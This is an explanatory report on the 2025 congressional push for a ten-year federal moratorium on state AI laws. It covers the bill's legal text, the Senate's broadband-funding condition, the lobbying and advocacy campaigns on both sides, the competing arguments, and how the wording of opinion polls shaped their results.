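# Safety and child-advocacy groups against the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

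## What would the moratorium have done, and how did it get into a budget bill?

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause, which both sides called the moratorium, that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The Senate rewrote the clause in June, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Several states had passed general AI laws but Congress had not, so the moratorium would have made much of the country's AI-specific regulation unenforceable, with no federal substitute.

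The moratorium relied on preemption, the principle under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide sympathetic to the measure, classes it as express preemption, in which Congress writes the prohibition into the statute itself. Congress usually does this to set one national rule. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a newsletter article critical of the moratorium, gives the examples of food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement. One partial exception is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred certain state taxes on internet access and commerce without putting a federal tax in their place.

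The budget bill offered a way to avoid a filibuster. Most contested bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome one, but a procedure called reconciliation lets certain fiscal bills pass with a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could pass such a bill without Democratic votes. However, the Byrd rule bars "extraneous" provisions from reconciliation bills. Frazier and Thierer thought the moratorium was most vulnerable under two of the rule's six tests, which exclude provisions that have no effect on the budget or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to some other aim. The parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises the presiding senator on whether a provision passes. A provision that fails is removed unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule, and the rest of the bill goes forward. The moratorium's sponsors therefore had to present a rule about state law as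 a matter of federal spending.

### From a think-tank post to section 43201

Thierer (2024), a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" moratorium in a post of 29 May 2024 and presented the same text to Congress's Joint Economic Committee six days later. Colorado had just enacted the first comprehensive state AI law, and California was considering SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced models. Thierer wanted Congress to limit federal as well as state regulation by ruling out new general-purpose AI regulators, licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms, and state or local rules that interfered with a national market. He did not specify how long the moratorium should last, and he accepted that states would need exceptions for education, insurance and law enforcement.

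A different version of the idea came from Congress. Jason Van Beek, the chief lobbyist of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that fought the moratorium, told Obsolete that preemption may have first gained support in December 2024, when a bipartisan House task force on AI suggested combining it with a strong federal standard. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-chaired the task force, was still linking the two in February 2025, when he told a technology conference, "We can't preempt something with nothing." Within months he was one of the moratorium's main backers in the House.

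Between those dates the Trump administration invited public comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and several companies asked for preemption. According to Obsolete's summary, Google wanted it alongside a unified national framework for frontier models, the most advanced ones. OpenAI also wanted a national framework, but a "purely voluntary" one. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards arrived. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked the federal government to override state laws and, in the passages that Obsolete quotes, named no standard to replace them. Amazon complained of a growing patchwork without explicitly requesting preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic did not raise the subject. The House clause went further than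 TechNet's request because it covered far more than frontier models and would have run its full ten years whether or not Congress adopted a standard.

It is less clear who turned these requests into bill text. A political consultant to the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that it was a coordinated effort by technology companies that already faced bills in several states. A technology lobbyist, also an opponent, called the clause a "fluke" that owed more to Andreessen Horowitz than to the largest companies. Both spoke anonymously. Thierer pressed the idea again in April 2025 in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a submission to a House Energy and Commerce Committee working group. On 11 May, the committee released budget text that included a ten-year moratorium (Tech Policy Press, 2025). It approved the text three days later by 29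 votes to 24, along party lines, and the full House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214.

### What the House text covered

The moratorium was section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act". The version that Congress published would have barred states and localities from enforcing, for ten years, any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" three kinds of technology in interstate commerce. States could have kept their existing laws and passed new ones, but could not have enforced them.

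Two of the three categories, AI models and AI systems, were broad. A system counted if even part of it ran on AI. The third, automated decision systems, did not require AI. It covered any process derived from statistical modelling or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision. A credit score from an ordinary statistical formula fits that description. So do the rent-setting algorithms that a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general mentioned when they warned Congress which state laws the moratorium would nullify.

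The House made two exemptions. One, which IAPP reported was a late addition, let states keep enforcing provisions that carried a criminal penalty. The other covered only laws that met three conditions. The law's primary purpose and effect had to be removing legal obstacles to AI or streamlining procedures to speed its adoption. It could place no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design standard, a documentation duty or civil liability, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable, cost-based and equal for AI and non-AI systems.

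Frazier and Thierer list these conditions as separate exceptions, so that a general ban on deceptive practices survives because it treats AI like everything else. But the bill joins the conditions with "and". On a literal reading, a general consumer protection statute would not be exempt, because no legislature passed it primarily to promote AI. It might have survived anyway if a court held that such a statute does not "regulate" AI. Frazier and Thierer pointed to the presumption against preemption, under which courts read unclear federal statutes as preserving the states' traditional powers, though they conceded that lawyers dispute its use in cases of express preemption. The bill did not define "regulating", so courts would have had to decide whether general laws survived.

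The answer was usually clearer for laws that name AI. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, rated a sample of state laws for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the groups that campaigned against the moratorium. Lima-Strong (2025) summarised the results in *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium*. Colorado's AI act, which sets a duty of reasonable care for those who develop or deploy high-risk systems, would likely have been blocked because it creates civil liability specifically for AI. Haykel gave the same rating to Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, a Republican senator's bill that requires businesses in some circumstances to tell consumers that they are dealing with generative AI.

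The moratorium's effect on deepfake laws depended on the kind of penalty. Virginia makes it a crime to use synthetic media to defraud or defame someone, and the House's exemption for criminal penalties seems to protect that law. ARI still rated it as possibly void, in a report that also covered the Senate's text of 5 June, which had no such exemption. Deepfake laws that relied on civil suits had no comparable protection in either chamber's version. Rules for a state's own agencies were the safest, since a government's internal use of AI is probably not interstate commerce.

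The main uncertainty was how the moratorium would affect privacy law. Texas lets residents opt out of automated profiling used in significant decisions about them. Haykel thought the moratorium might void that statute because the opt-out in effect regulates automated decisions. Frazier and Thierer expected general privacy laws to stay largely enforceable and the moratorium to block only provisions aimed at AI.

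Because of such disagreements, no single count could settle how many laws the moratorium would affect. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found more than 200 state laws that the moratorium would likely preempt, according to Obsolete. A count limited to statutes that name AI, leaving out criminal provisions and rules for state agencies, would be lower than one that included privacy and social media laws. ARI rated over a dozen laws and gave no total. The larger figures in circulation, Thierer's 700 in 2024 and the 1,000 that he and Frazier cited for the first five months of 2025, were counts of proposals, including federal ones, rather than laws in force.

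### The Senate's broadband condition

The House had put its ban alongside a $500 million appropriation for AI in the Commerce Department's computer systems, but the ban would have applied even to states that received none of the money. Inside Global Tech (2025), a legal blog, judged that this would likely have violated the Byrd rule.

On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, released a replacement that tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet access to unserved places. The full text, reprinted in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend it on infrastructure for AI. It barred the Commerce Department from committing BEAD money to any state not observing a ten-year moratorium,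 and let the department "deobligate", or take back, grants already awarded to such a state. The committee also dropped the exemption for criminal penalties and loosened the wording on generally applicable laws to mention the common law.

Formally, a state could now refuse the money and keep its laws. But the committee had kept the House's central sentence almost unchanged, under which no participating state "may enforce" an AI law. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that courts would probably treat those words as a prohibition that private parties could invoke, as courts had done with similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act. Under that reading, an AI company facing a state lawsuit could have raised the moratorium as a defence, and a judge could have dismissed the case, whatever the Commerce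 Department chose to do about the grant. Arnold and Bullock thought this alone created a Byrd rule problem, because a right for outsiders to sue is hard to describe as a necessary condition of a grant.

### $500 million or $42.45 billion

The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted the broadband version at first. Senate Budget Committee Democrats announced her advice on Saturday 21 June (MLex, *Proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement survives US Senate's Byrd rule*, 2025; Hendrix, *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle in US Senate*, 2025). The decision surprised people on both sides. Vice President JD Vance and the Republican senator John Cornyn had predicted that the moratorium would be dropped from the bill, and Van Beek, a Senate aide for two decades before he joined the Future of Life Institute, told Obsolete he had "never seen that before".

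Senators then disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz maintained that the condition applied only to the new $500 million, and by 25 June he had issued a revision that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025), relabelled the moratorium as "voluntary" and a "temporary pause". Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the condition reached the entire programme. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she explained that the text blocked funds under "this section", which was the whole BEAD statute. The government had already committed the $42.45 billion to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. Under the new language, they could not do so until they certified that they were observing the moratorium.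 Arnold and Bullock, who were outside the partisan dispute, also thought this was the most likely reading in court.

Cantwell's example was Utah, which had an AI disclosure law and an allocation of $317 million, about 0.75 per cent of the programme. If the government divided the new $500 million in the same proportions, Utah would get roughly $3.7 million. On Cruz's account, Utah would forgo that $3.7 million in new money if it kept enforcing its law, whereas on Cantwell's it would risk the $317 million it was already counting on, about 85 times as much.

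Cruz and Cantwell met MacDonough on the night of Wednesday 25 June, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in ‘big, beautiful bill’*, and on Thursday senators disclosed that she had reopened her review and wanted the moratorium rewritten. On Friday 27 June Senate Democrats announced her ruling that the moratorium could stay in the bill as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

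Obsolete read the rewritten text as giving states less protection than that announcement suggests. A state that declined the new money no longer risked its BEAD share, but a state that took any of it still put its whole share at risk. For Utah, the three positions compare as follows.

| Reading of the text | Utah declines the new money and enforces its AI law | Utah takes the new money and enforces its AI law |
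|---|---|---|
| Cruz, 25 June text | Nothing at risk | About $3.7 million at risk |
| Cantwell, 25 June text | $317 million at risk | About $321 million at risk |
| Obsolete, rewritten text | Nothing at risk | About $321 million at risk |

The offer would have put more pressure on some states than others. Montana and New York were due similar sums from BEAD, but Obsolete calculated that Montana's came to 22 per cent of its state budget and New York's to 0.3 per cent. Poorer, more rural and mostly Republican states had the strongest reason to accept, although they were also less inclined to regulate AI. The law professor Gabe Weil observed that in many of these states the governor alone could have taken the money, binding the state to the moratorium for years after the governor left office.

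## Who campaigned on each side, and what did they argue?

Groups with different causes opposed the moratorium. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit led by James Steyer, reviews media and technology for parents and teachers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, warns that companies may build AI systems that nobody can control. Encode and ARI lobby in Washington for AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads ARI. The CAIS Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco.

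### The opponents' campaign

Demand Progress, a technology policy group, coordinated the broadest letter, which more than 140 organisations signed. It went to Congress on 19 May, five days after the House committee approved the moratorium. The signatories listed in NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) include the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Musicians, Greenpeace USA and a union of workers at Google's parent company. ARI, Encode and Common Sense Media also signed, but FLI and the CAIS Action Fund are not on the list. The coalition wrote again on 25 June, telling senators in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) that no version of the moratorium was acceptable.

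A separate letter on 21 May focused on children. Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's use of technology, led 77 advocacy groups in asking congressional leaders to reject the moratorium. The signatories complained that the House would wipe out state AI laws "without putting new federal protections in place" (Common Sense Media, 2025).

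On 3 June, 260 state lawmakers sent a letter of their own. They came from all 50 states and included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to ARI's Chris MacKenzie in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Brandon Guffey, a Republican from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democrat from South Dakota, led the effort. ARI publicised the letter and Encode applauded it, but neither claimed to have organised it.

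ARI also helped run a public petition with Accountable Tech and Public Citizen. MacKenzie reported in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* that it collected 25,000 names in its first two weeks. By 17 June the total had passed 60,000, and Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports had joined the coordinators, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). The campaign listed Encode among its supporters. Demand Progress (2025) reported more than 100,000 people for its own campaigns, but these concerned "reckless AI policies" generally and may have reached many of the same people.

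FLI worked mostly through the press. It released a video advertisement against preemption, and its chief lobbyist, Van Beek, told reporters that a nail salon in Washington would have more rules to follow than the AI companies under the moratorium, according to Future of Life Institute's *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025). Van Beek also had a useful connection to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, because he had worked on Thune's 2004 campaign before becoming a Senate aide.

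Encode's lobbying is better documented because federal law requires disclosure. Encode AI (2025) reported $50,000 in expenses for April to June and listed the preemption of state AI laws among the subjects it raised with the House and the Senate. That sum also covered its work on a defence bill and the Take It Down Act, which deals with sexual images posted without consent.

There is much less evidence of campaigning by the CAIS Action Fund. The Center for AI Safety's *Senate Removes State AI Regulation Moratorium*, a newsletter issue about the vote, describes no campaign by the centre or the fund. AI Frontiers, a commentary platform that the centre promotes, published an essay against the moratorium by O’Donoghue (2025) on 25 June, which is evidence of sympathy with the opposition but not of lobbying.

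### The supporters' campaign

Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) found that technology companies largely left the public argument to trade associations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent the Senate a letter on 9 June with more than 170 signatories, nearly all of them state and local chambers. No large technology company signed, and the few national associations that did included the Meat Institute and the Independent Petroleum Association of America.

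The companies lobbied partly through INCOMPAS, a trade association led by the former congressman Chip Pickering. He pressed for the moratorium on behalf of members including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, which summarised a Financial Times report of 18 June. TechNet's role in these weeks is less clear. Its best-documented contribution is its earlier request to the White House for a moratorium limited to frontier models.

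The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, said it was spending a seven-figure sum on cable and digital advertisements to support the moratorium, in a statement to Punchbowl News that Obsolete cites. Axios (2025) had earlier reported the group's seven-figure campaign for a television spot about the AI race with China, on 8 May, three days before the House committee released the moratorium. The lines Axios quoted did not mention state law, and it is not clear whether the two sums overlapped. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* describes the group's previous advertising against technology regulation.

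In the last week of June, Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz shared social media posts in favour of the moratorium, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, urged Republicans to keep it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also used social media to support the moratorium. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already called it the "correct small government position".

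Thierer, of R Street, made much of the policy case for the moratorium. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, defended it for the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank. The institute also replied to a group of Republican governors who were sceptical of it.

### Money, and a split among AI companies

Neither think tank publishes a full list of donors. Obsolete reported that Google and Amazon partly fund R Street, and described the Abundance Institute as backed by the Koch network. Chilson told Politico that the institute's donors included "Silicon Valley and Austin types". These links are a reason to read the groups' cost estimates carefully, though Thierer had publicly proposed a moratorium a year before the House adopted one.

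Lobbying disclosures allow a rough comparison of resources. The company figures below come from Axios (2025), and Encode's comes from its own filing.

| Organisation | Federal lobbying, April–June 2025 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | For the moratorium |
| Amazon | $4.5 million | For, through lobbyists |
| Google | $3.2 million | For, through lobbyists |
| Anthropic | $910,000 | Against |
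| Andreessen Horowitz | $790,000 | For |
| OpenAI (for-profit arm) | $620,000 | For preemption |
| Encode | $50,000 | Against |

Meta spent more than 100 times as much as Encode, but these totals cover all subjects, and Meta's included trade, radio spectrum and misinformation. Meta's spending had fallen from $8 million the previous quarter. Anthropic's spending had risen from $360,000, and the company listed the AI provisions of the budget bill among its topics. The figures exclude advertising and most spending by trade associations.

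The safety side later raised much more money. Carson co-founded Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and has ties to three political action committees. By June 2026 it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). None of that money paid for the 2025 campaign, but it makes it harder to describe the dispute as one between unfunded advocates and a united industry.

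Anthropic had already disagreed with its competitors over the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times on 5 June that the measure was "far too blunt an instrument". He sympathised with the wish for simpler rules but thought a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He instead asked Congress for transparency rules for AI companies, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

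Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* replied that an established company has an interest in rules that its rivals would struggle to meet. Anthropic does have that interest, although transparency rules like those Amodei proposed would bind Anthropic too. The same suspicion applies to the companies that lobbied for the moratorium, which expected it to save them money.

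OpenAI took a position between these two. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, endorsed preemption in a LinkedIn post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview that a patchwork of state rules would "probably be a real mess", but he still wanted narrow regulation of risky capabilities. Microsoft, which had often been friendlier to regulation than other large companies, supported the moratorium. Fred Humphries, its head of US government affairs, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security".

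### Do state laws conflict?

Humphries made the supporters' main argument, that a company selling across the country would have to learn and follow a different AI law in each state. The Chamber's signatories thought that even states without AI laws would be affected, because companies would build one national product to satisfy the stricter states.

Small firms were central to this case. On 27 June, seven small-business associations sent lawmakers a letter, published by U.S. Black Chambers (2025), citing an estimate that California's rules on automated decisions would cost each business between $21,874 and $32,810 in the first year. They argued that similar laws elsewhere would multiply the expense, but acknowledged that the estimate was for a draft California had since softened. They and the Chamber also cited a finding that a quarter of small businesses avoided AI tools because of legal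 or compliance concerns. That figure came from the Chamber's 2024 report, and it reflects owners' worries about the law rather than what any state law had cost them.

Obsolete disputed the description of state AI laws as "conflicting" and asked the moratorium's supporters for two that a company could not obey at the same time. Chilson answered that state legislation contained 57 different definitions of AI, but gave no example of contradictory duties. Colorado requires employers to keep hiring data to show that their systems do not discriminate. California lets people have their data deleted, but allows a company to retain data that another law requires it to keep, so a company can obey both laws.

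This refutes the claim that companies faced impossible demands, but not the complaint about cost, because a company that can comply with 50 different definitions still has to pay someone to read them. Obsolete noted that companies usually follow the strictest rule that applies to them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that if national companies build to the strictest standard, California can in practice set policy for Texas, whose voters have no say in it.

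Some opponents accepted part of the case for preemption. Researchers at CSMaP, a New York University centre that studies social media and politics, agreed that uneven state laws give citizens unequal protection and that companies find uniform rules easier to follow. Haykel, writing for ARI, conceded that preemption could spare small firms high compliance costs. They objected to removing the state rules without replacing them.

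The Carnegie Endowment offered a more general test from economic theory. States are better placed to regulate when local markets differ, when local regulators have the right expertise, and when consumers gain more from rules that fit their situation than companies lose from rules that vary by state. By that test, the case for national rules is fairly strong for the design of a general-purpose model, which is the same product everywhere, and weaker for the use of AI in a particular state's schools. But the test is for choosing between state and federal regulation, and the moratorium included no federal regulation.

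### Competition with China

Supporters also argued that the moratorium would help the United States compete with China, because state rules would slow American developers while Chinese ones moved ahead. Cruz's committee titled its fact sheet "Investing In AI and Beating China in the AI Race", and Pickering called the measure "equally important in the race against China", as AppleInsider reported.

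Obsolete replied that China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. In June 2025, for example, Chinese companies disabled image recognition in their chatbots during the national university entrance exams to prevent cheating. Yet China had reduced the American lead from years to months, according to reports that Obsolete cited. This is good evidence that a country can regulate AI and still advance quickly. It does not show that regulation imposes no burden, and because China's rules are national, they are little help in judging the burden of 50 separate systems. The moratorium's supporters did not identify a state law that had set an American developer back against a Chinese one.

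### What would replace the state laws?

Most opponents rejected the moratorium mainly because it came with no federal standard. The 77 groups warned that AI companies would get "no rules, no accountability, and total control".

Frazier and Thierer answered that AI companies would still have to obey laws on civil rights, product defects and deceptive practices. They quoted Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". They also compared the moratorium to the limits Congress put on state telecommunications rules and internet taxes in the 1990s, when it relied on existing law for the rest. They were right that "no rules" was an exaggeration, as was Van Beek's remark about nail salons.

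The Demand Progress coalition argued, however, that without AI-specific transparency laws, state regulators would often be unable to see enough of a system to enforce even their general laws against discrimination. A job applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects because of race has a claim under civil rights law, but may never learn that an algorithm was involved. Illinois had tried to solve that problem by requiring employers to notify workers when they use AI in employment decisions, but Haykel thought the moratorium would probably void that law. The House's drafting also left doubt about whether the general laws would survive. Cruz tried to settle that doubt on 25 June with a revision specifying that states could still pass "tech-neutral laws".

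Supporters added that a pause would give Congress time to write a national standard. American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* promised that federal and state officials would use the pause to collaborate. Opponents doubted this because of what had happened with earlier technologies. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, pointed out that California had passed a data privacy law in 2018 amid similar warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and that six years later Congress still had not passed a national equivalent. He blamed companies that ask states to wait for federal rules and then lobby against them.

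Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance argued that the moratorium would make a federal law harder to pass. At present, companies that dislike a patchwork of state laws have a reason to accept a federal law in exchange for preemption. If Congress gave them preemption first, Hiner argued, they would have "all the leverage" to stop federal legislation. ARI took a similar position. Carson was willing to debate preempting a targeted set of state laws once Congress had passed a federal framework, but objected that this proposal had "nothing to offer" in return.

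### Ten years and states' rights

Both sides appealed to the speed of AI development. Altman feared that a rule that took several years to draft would be outdated when it arrived, and the Chamber also cited rapid change as a reason to hold the states back. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion because he expected AI to change the world fundamentally within two years. He wrote that "in 10 years, all bets are off", which Fortune (2025) later quoted. Even Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, told Bloomberg that a decade "might be a little long".

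Congress could have ended the ten-year moratorium early or legislated while it ran, but either would have required a new federal law, and Congress's record was the reason opponents were worried. If AI changes unpredictably, it is more valuable to have 50 legislatures able to respond and to be able to correct a bad rule quickly. The need for quick correction favours narrow laws that legislatures can easily amend, rather than preventing states from enforcing any.

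The lawmakers' letter combined this point with an argument for states' rights. Its signatories welcomed federal attention to AI but cited "the long absence of federal action" on privacy and social media, in a passage reprinted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay posted by the New York State Senate, the Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester and the AI researcher Gary Marcus warned of a precedent that whichever party held power in Washington could use to override the states on other subjects.

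This argument carried particular weight with Republicans who had state AI laws to defend. Governor Ron DeSantis pointed to child-safety measures he had signed in Florida, and Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against the unauthorised use of musicians' voices. Frazier and Thierer replied that the Constitution makes Congress, not the states, responsible for interstate commerce. That answers the legal objection, but whether Congress should use this power without setting its own standard is a political question, and on that these Republicans sided with the Democrats.

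### Child safety and severe risks

Child safety was the most prominent theme of the joint campaign. The 77 groups cited sexualised AI companions and the algorithms that recommend posts to children on social media, examples that parents of either party could recognise. Steyer compared the moratorium to the years in which Congress left social media unregulated and companies "used our kids as guinea pigs". The groups overstated the effect when they wrote that the moratorium would stop states from enacting any AI legislation. It blocked only enforcement, though design requirements for companion chatbots would have meant little without it.

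The AI safety groups were also concerned that the moratorium would limit state laws on powerful AI models, but this received far less attention. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June with strong majorities from both parties. It would require developers of powerful AI models to test them for safety and assess their risks. Haykel observed that both the House and Senate versions of the moratorium would curb RAISE and any successor to SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed in 2024. The Demand Progress letter mentioned cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons, but only in one clause at the end of a list that began with rental prices. Encode's public statement on the lawmakers' letter was about deepfakes and scams, although Encode lobbied Congress in the same quarter on weapons of mass destruction in the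 defence bill.

Frazier and Thierer, by contrast, put RAISE near the centre of their case. They used it and a similar Illinois bill to show how reporting duties and outside audits could accumulate, especially for smaller laboratories. Yet SB 1047, the model for this kind of law, had mainly targeted the largest developers. The small-business associations cited figures about a different kind of regulation, which covers automated decisions by ordinary businesses.

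The fight over the moratorium may also have helped RAISE. The bill's supporters had feared that New York's senators, Chuck Schumer and Kirsten Gillibrand, would press Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, much as Nancy Pelosi had opposed SB 1047 in California. The political consultant who spoke to Obsolete thought that tying preemption to President Trump's budget bill had made it harder for national Democrats to publicly oppose any state AI law.

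The safety groups and the child advocates could agree to reject the whole moratorium, but they might have disagreed on how to amend it. An exemption for child-protection laws would have met many of Common Sense Media's objections but left RAISE unenforceable. A federal transparency law for frontier models, of the kind Amodei wanted, could have addressed some severe risks without giving parents any new protection from companion chatbots.

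## What did the polls show, and how much did the wording matter?

Both sides cited polls to claim public support. Common Sense Media announced in late May 2025 that voters opposed the moratorium by more than two to one. TechNet surveyed voters a few days later and announced that 76 per cent wanted a single national AI policy. The results look contradictory mainly because the pollsters asked about different things.

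### Polls before the Senate vote

Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters for Common Sense Media on 20–22 May, as the House was finishing its bill. Fifty-nine per cent opposed including a provision in the budget bill that would preempt state AI regulation for ten years, and 25 per cent supported it. The margin of error was 3.4 points, according to Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation*. Republicans also opposed the provision, by 50 per cent to 31, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025).

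The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank whose scholars had criticised the moratorium, got a similar result with a simpler question. On 18 June its polling partner, YouGov, asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 about "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Toscano and Bailey's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reported that 55 per cent opposed it, 18 per cent supported it and 27 per cent were unsure. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 36 per cent to 7. By then the Senate had tied the moratorium to broadband money, but YouGov did not mention this, so its question describes the House's version better than the one senators were debating.

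TechNet hired Morning Consult, which surveyed 2,065 registered voters online on 3–4 June. It asked them to choose between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", even if neither option matched their view exactly. According to TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), 71 per cent chose the national policy and 29 per cent the state policies. When Morning Consult repeated the question at the end of the survey, after a series of arguments, the split was 76 to 24.

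Political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled Americans in April, before the House committee released the moratorium. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) reported in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, an article for The Conversation, that 58 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, including 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. They offered this as evidence that the Senate's vote matched public opinion. But someone who wants strict regulation may want it from Congress, the states or both, so the result does not show what people thought about preemption.

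Common Sense Media commissioned a poll on the moratorium. No comparable poll is known from the other groups at the centre of this campaign, including FLI, Encode, ARI and the CAIS Action Fund. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), Public Citizen's compilation of AI polling, lists only two polls in its section on preemption, the Echelon poll and a later one from the Institute for Family Studies. It also includes an October 2025 FLI survey, but that survey was about the development of advanced AI. ARI could still use Echelon's numbers, which Common Sense Media cited when it announced the two groups' joint petition in June.

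### A national policy that the moratorium did not contain

TechNet's questionnaire did not mention the moratorium. It offered voters the option of a national policy, which the moratorium did not include, so a voter who wanted Congress to regulate AI companies strictly could choose that option and still oppose the moratorium. The question was also about policy on AI "development", while the moratorium would have applied to many laws about how employers, landlords and others use AI.

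TechNet's question about a national policy had no "don't know" option. The survey's agree-or-disagree questions did, and between 17 and 23 per cent of respondents chose it. If a fifth of respondents had done so on the national policy question, and the rest had divided as before, support would have been about 57 per cent instead of 71.

The arguments in the middle of the survey mattered less. Morning Consult told respondents that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and asked whether they worried that this would help China or hurt small companies. One question briefly gave the opposing view that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead. By the end, the national policy had gained 88 of the 2,065 respondents, or about four points. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 1,978 voters on 22–24 November, support for the national policy rose from 71–29 to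 75–25, according to TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025). Most of the majority favored the national policy before hearing these arguments, but TechNet's June announcement, *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025), used the higher number from the end of the survey.

Independent polling also suggests that people want national rules. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults from a panel selected at random rather than made up of volunteers. It asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52 per cent chose the federal government, 15 per cent chose the states, and 33 per cent were unsure. Without the unsure group, the split is 78 to 22, close to TechNet's.

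But people who want the federal government to lead can also want states to regulate AI. In Echelon's poll, 73 per cent wanted both levels of government to regulate it, an option that the TechNet and Annenberg polls did not offer. Echelon also found that 53 per cent trusted state and local leaders more than Washington to regulate AI appropriately, while 15 per cent trusted Washington more. Some voters may think Congress should regulate AI but not expect it to do it well.

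The effect of the wording is clearest in late 2025, when Republicans in Congress were again considering preemption, this time in the annual defence bill. Three sponsors ran polls on preemption in November, and a fourth ran one in December after President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws.

The Institute for Family Studies and YouGov asked about blocking state regulation through a provision added to "a military spending bill". The institute's *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports that 57 per cent opposed this and 19 per cent favoured it. Trump voters opposed it by 43 per cent to 25, with 32 per cent unsure. The wording combined two possible objections, because a voter might accept preemption but dislike putting it in a military bill.

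Demand Progress, another opponent of the moratorium, asked 2,257 likely voters more directly whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. They favoured the states by 52 per cent to 35, according to its *National AI Toplines* (2025). Tavern Research, which ran the survey, had first asked whether technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, and that question probably helped Demand Progress' side.

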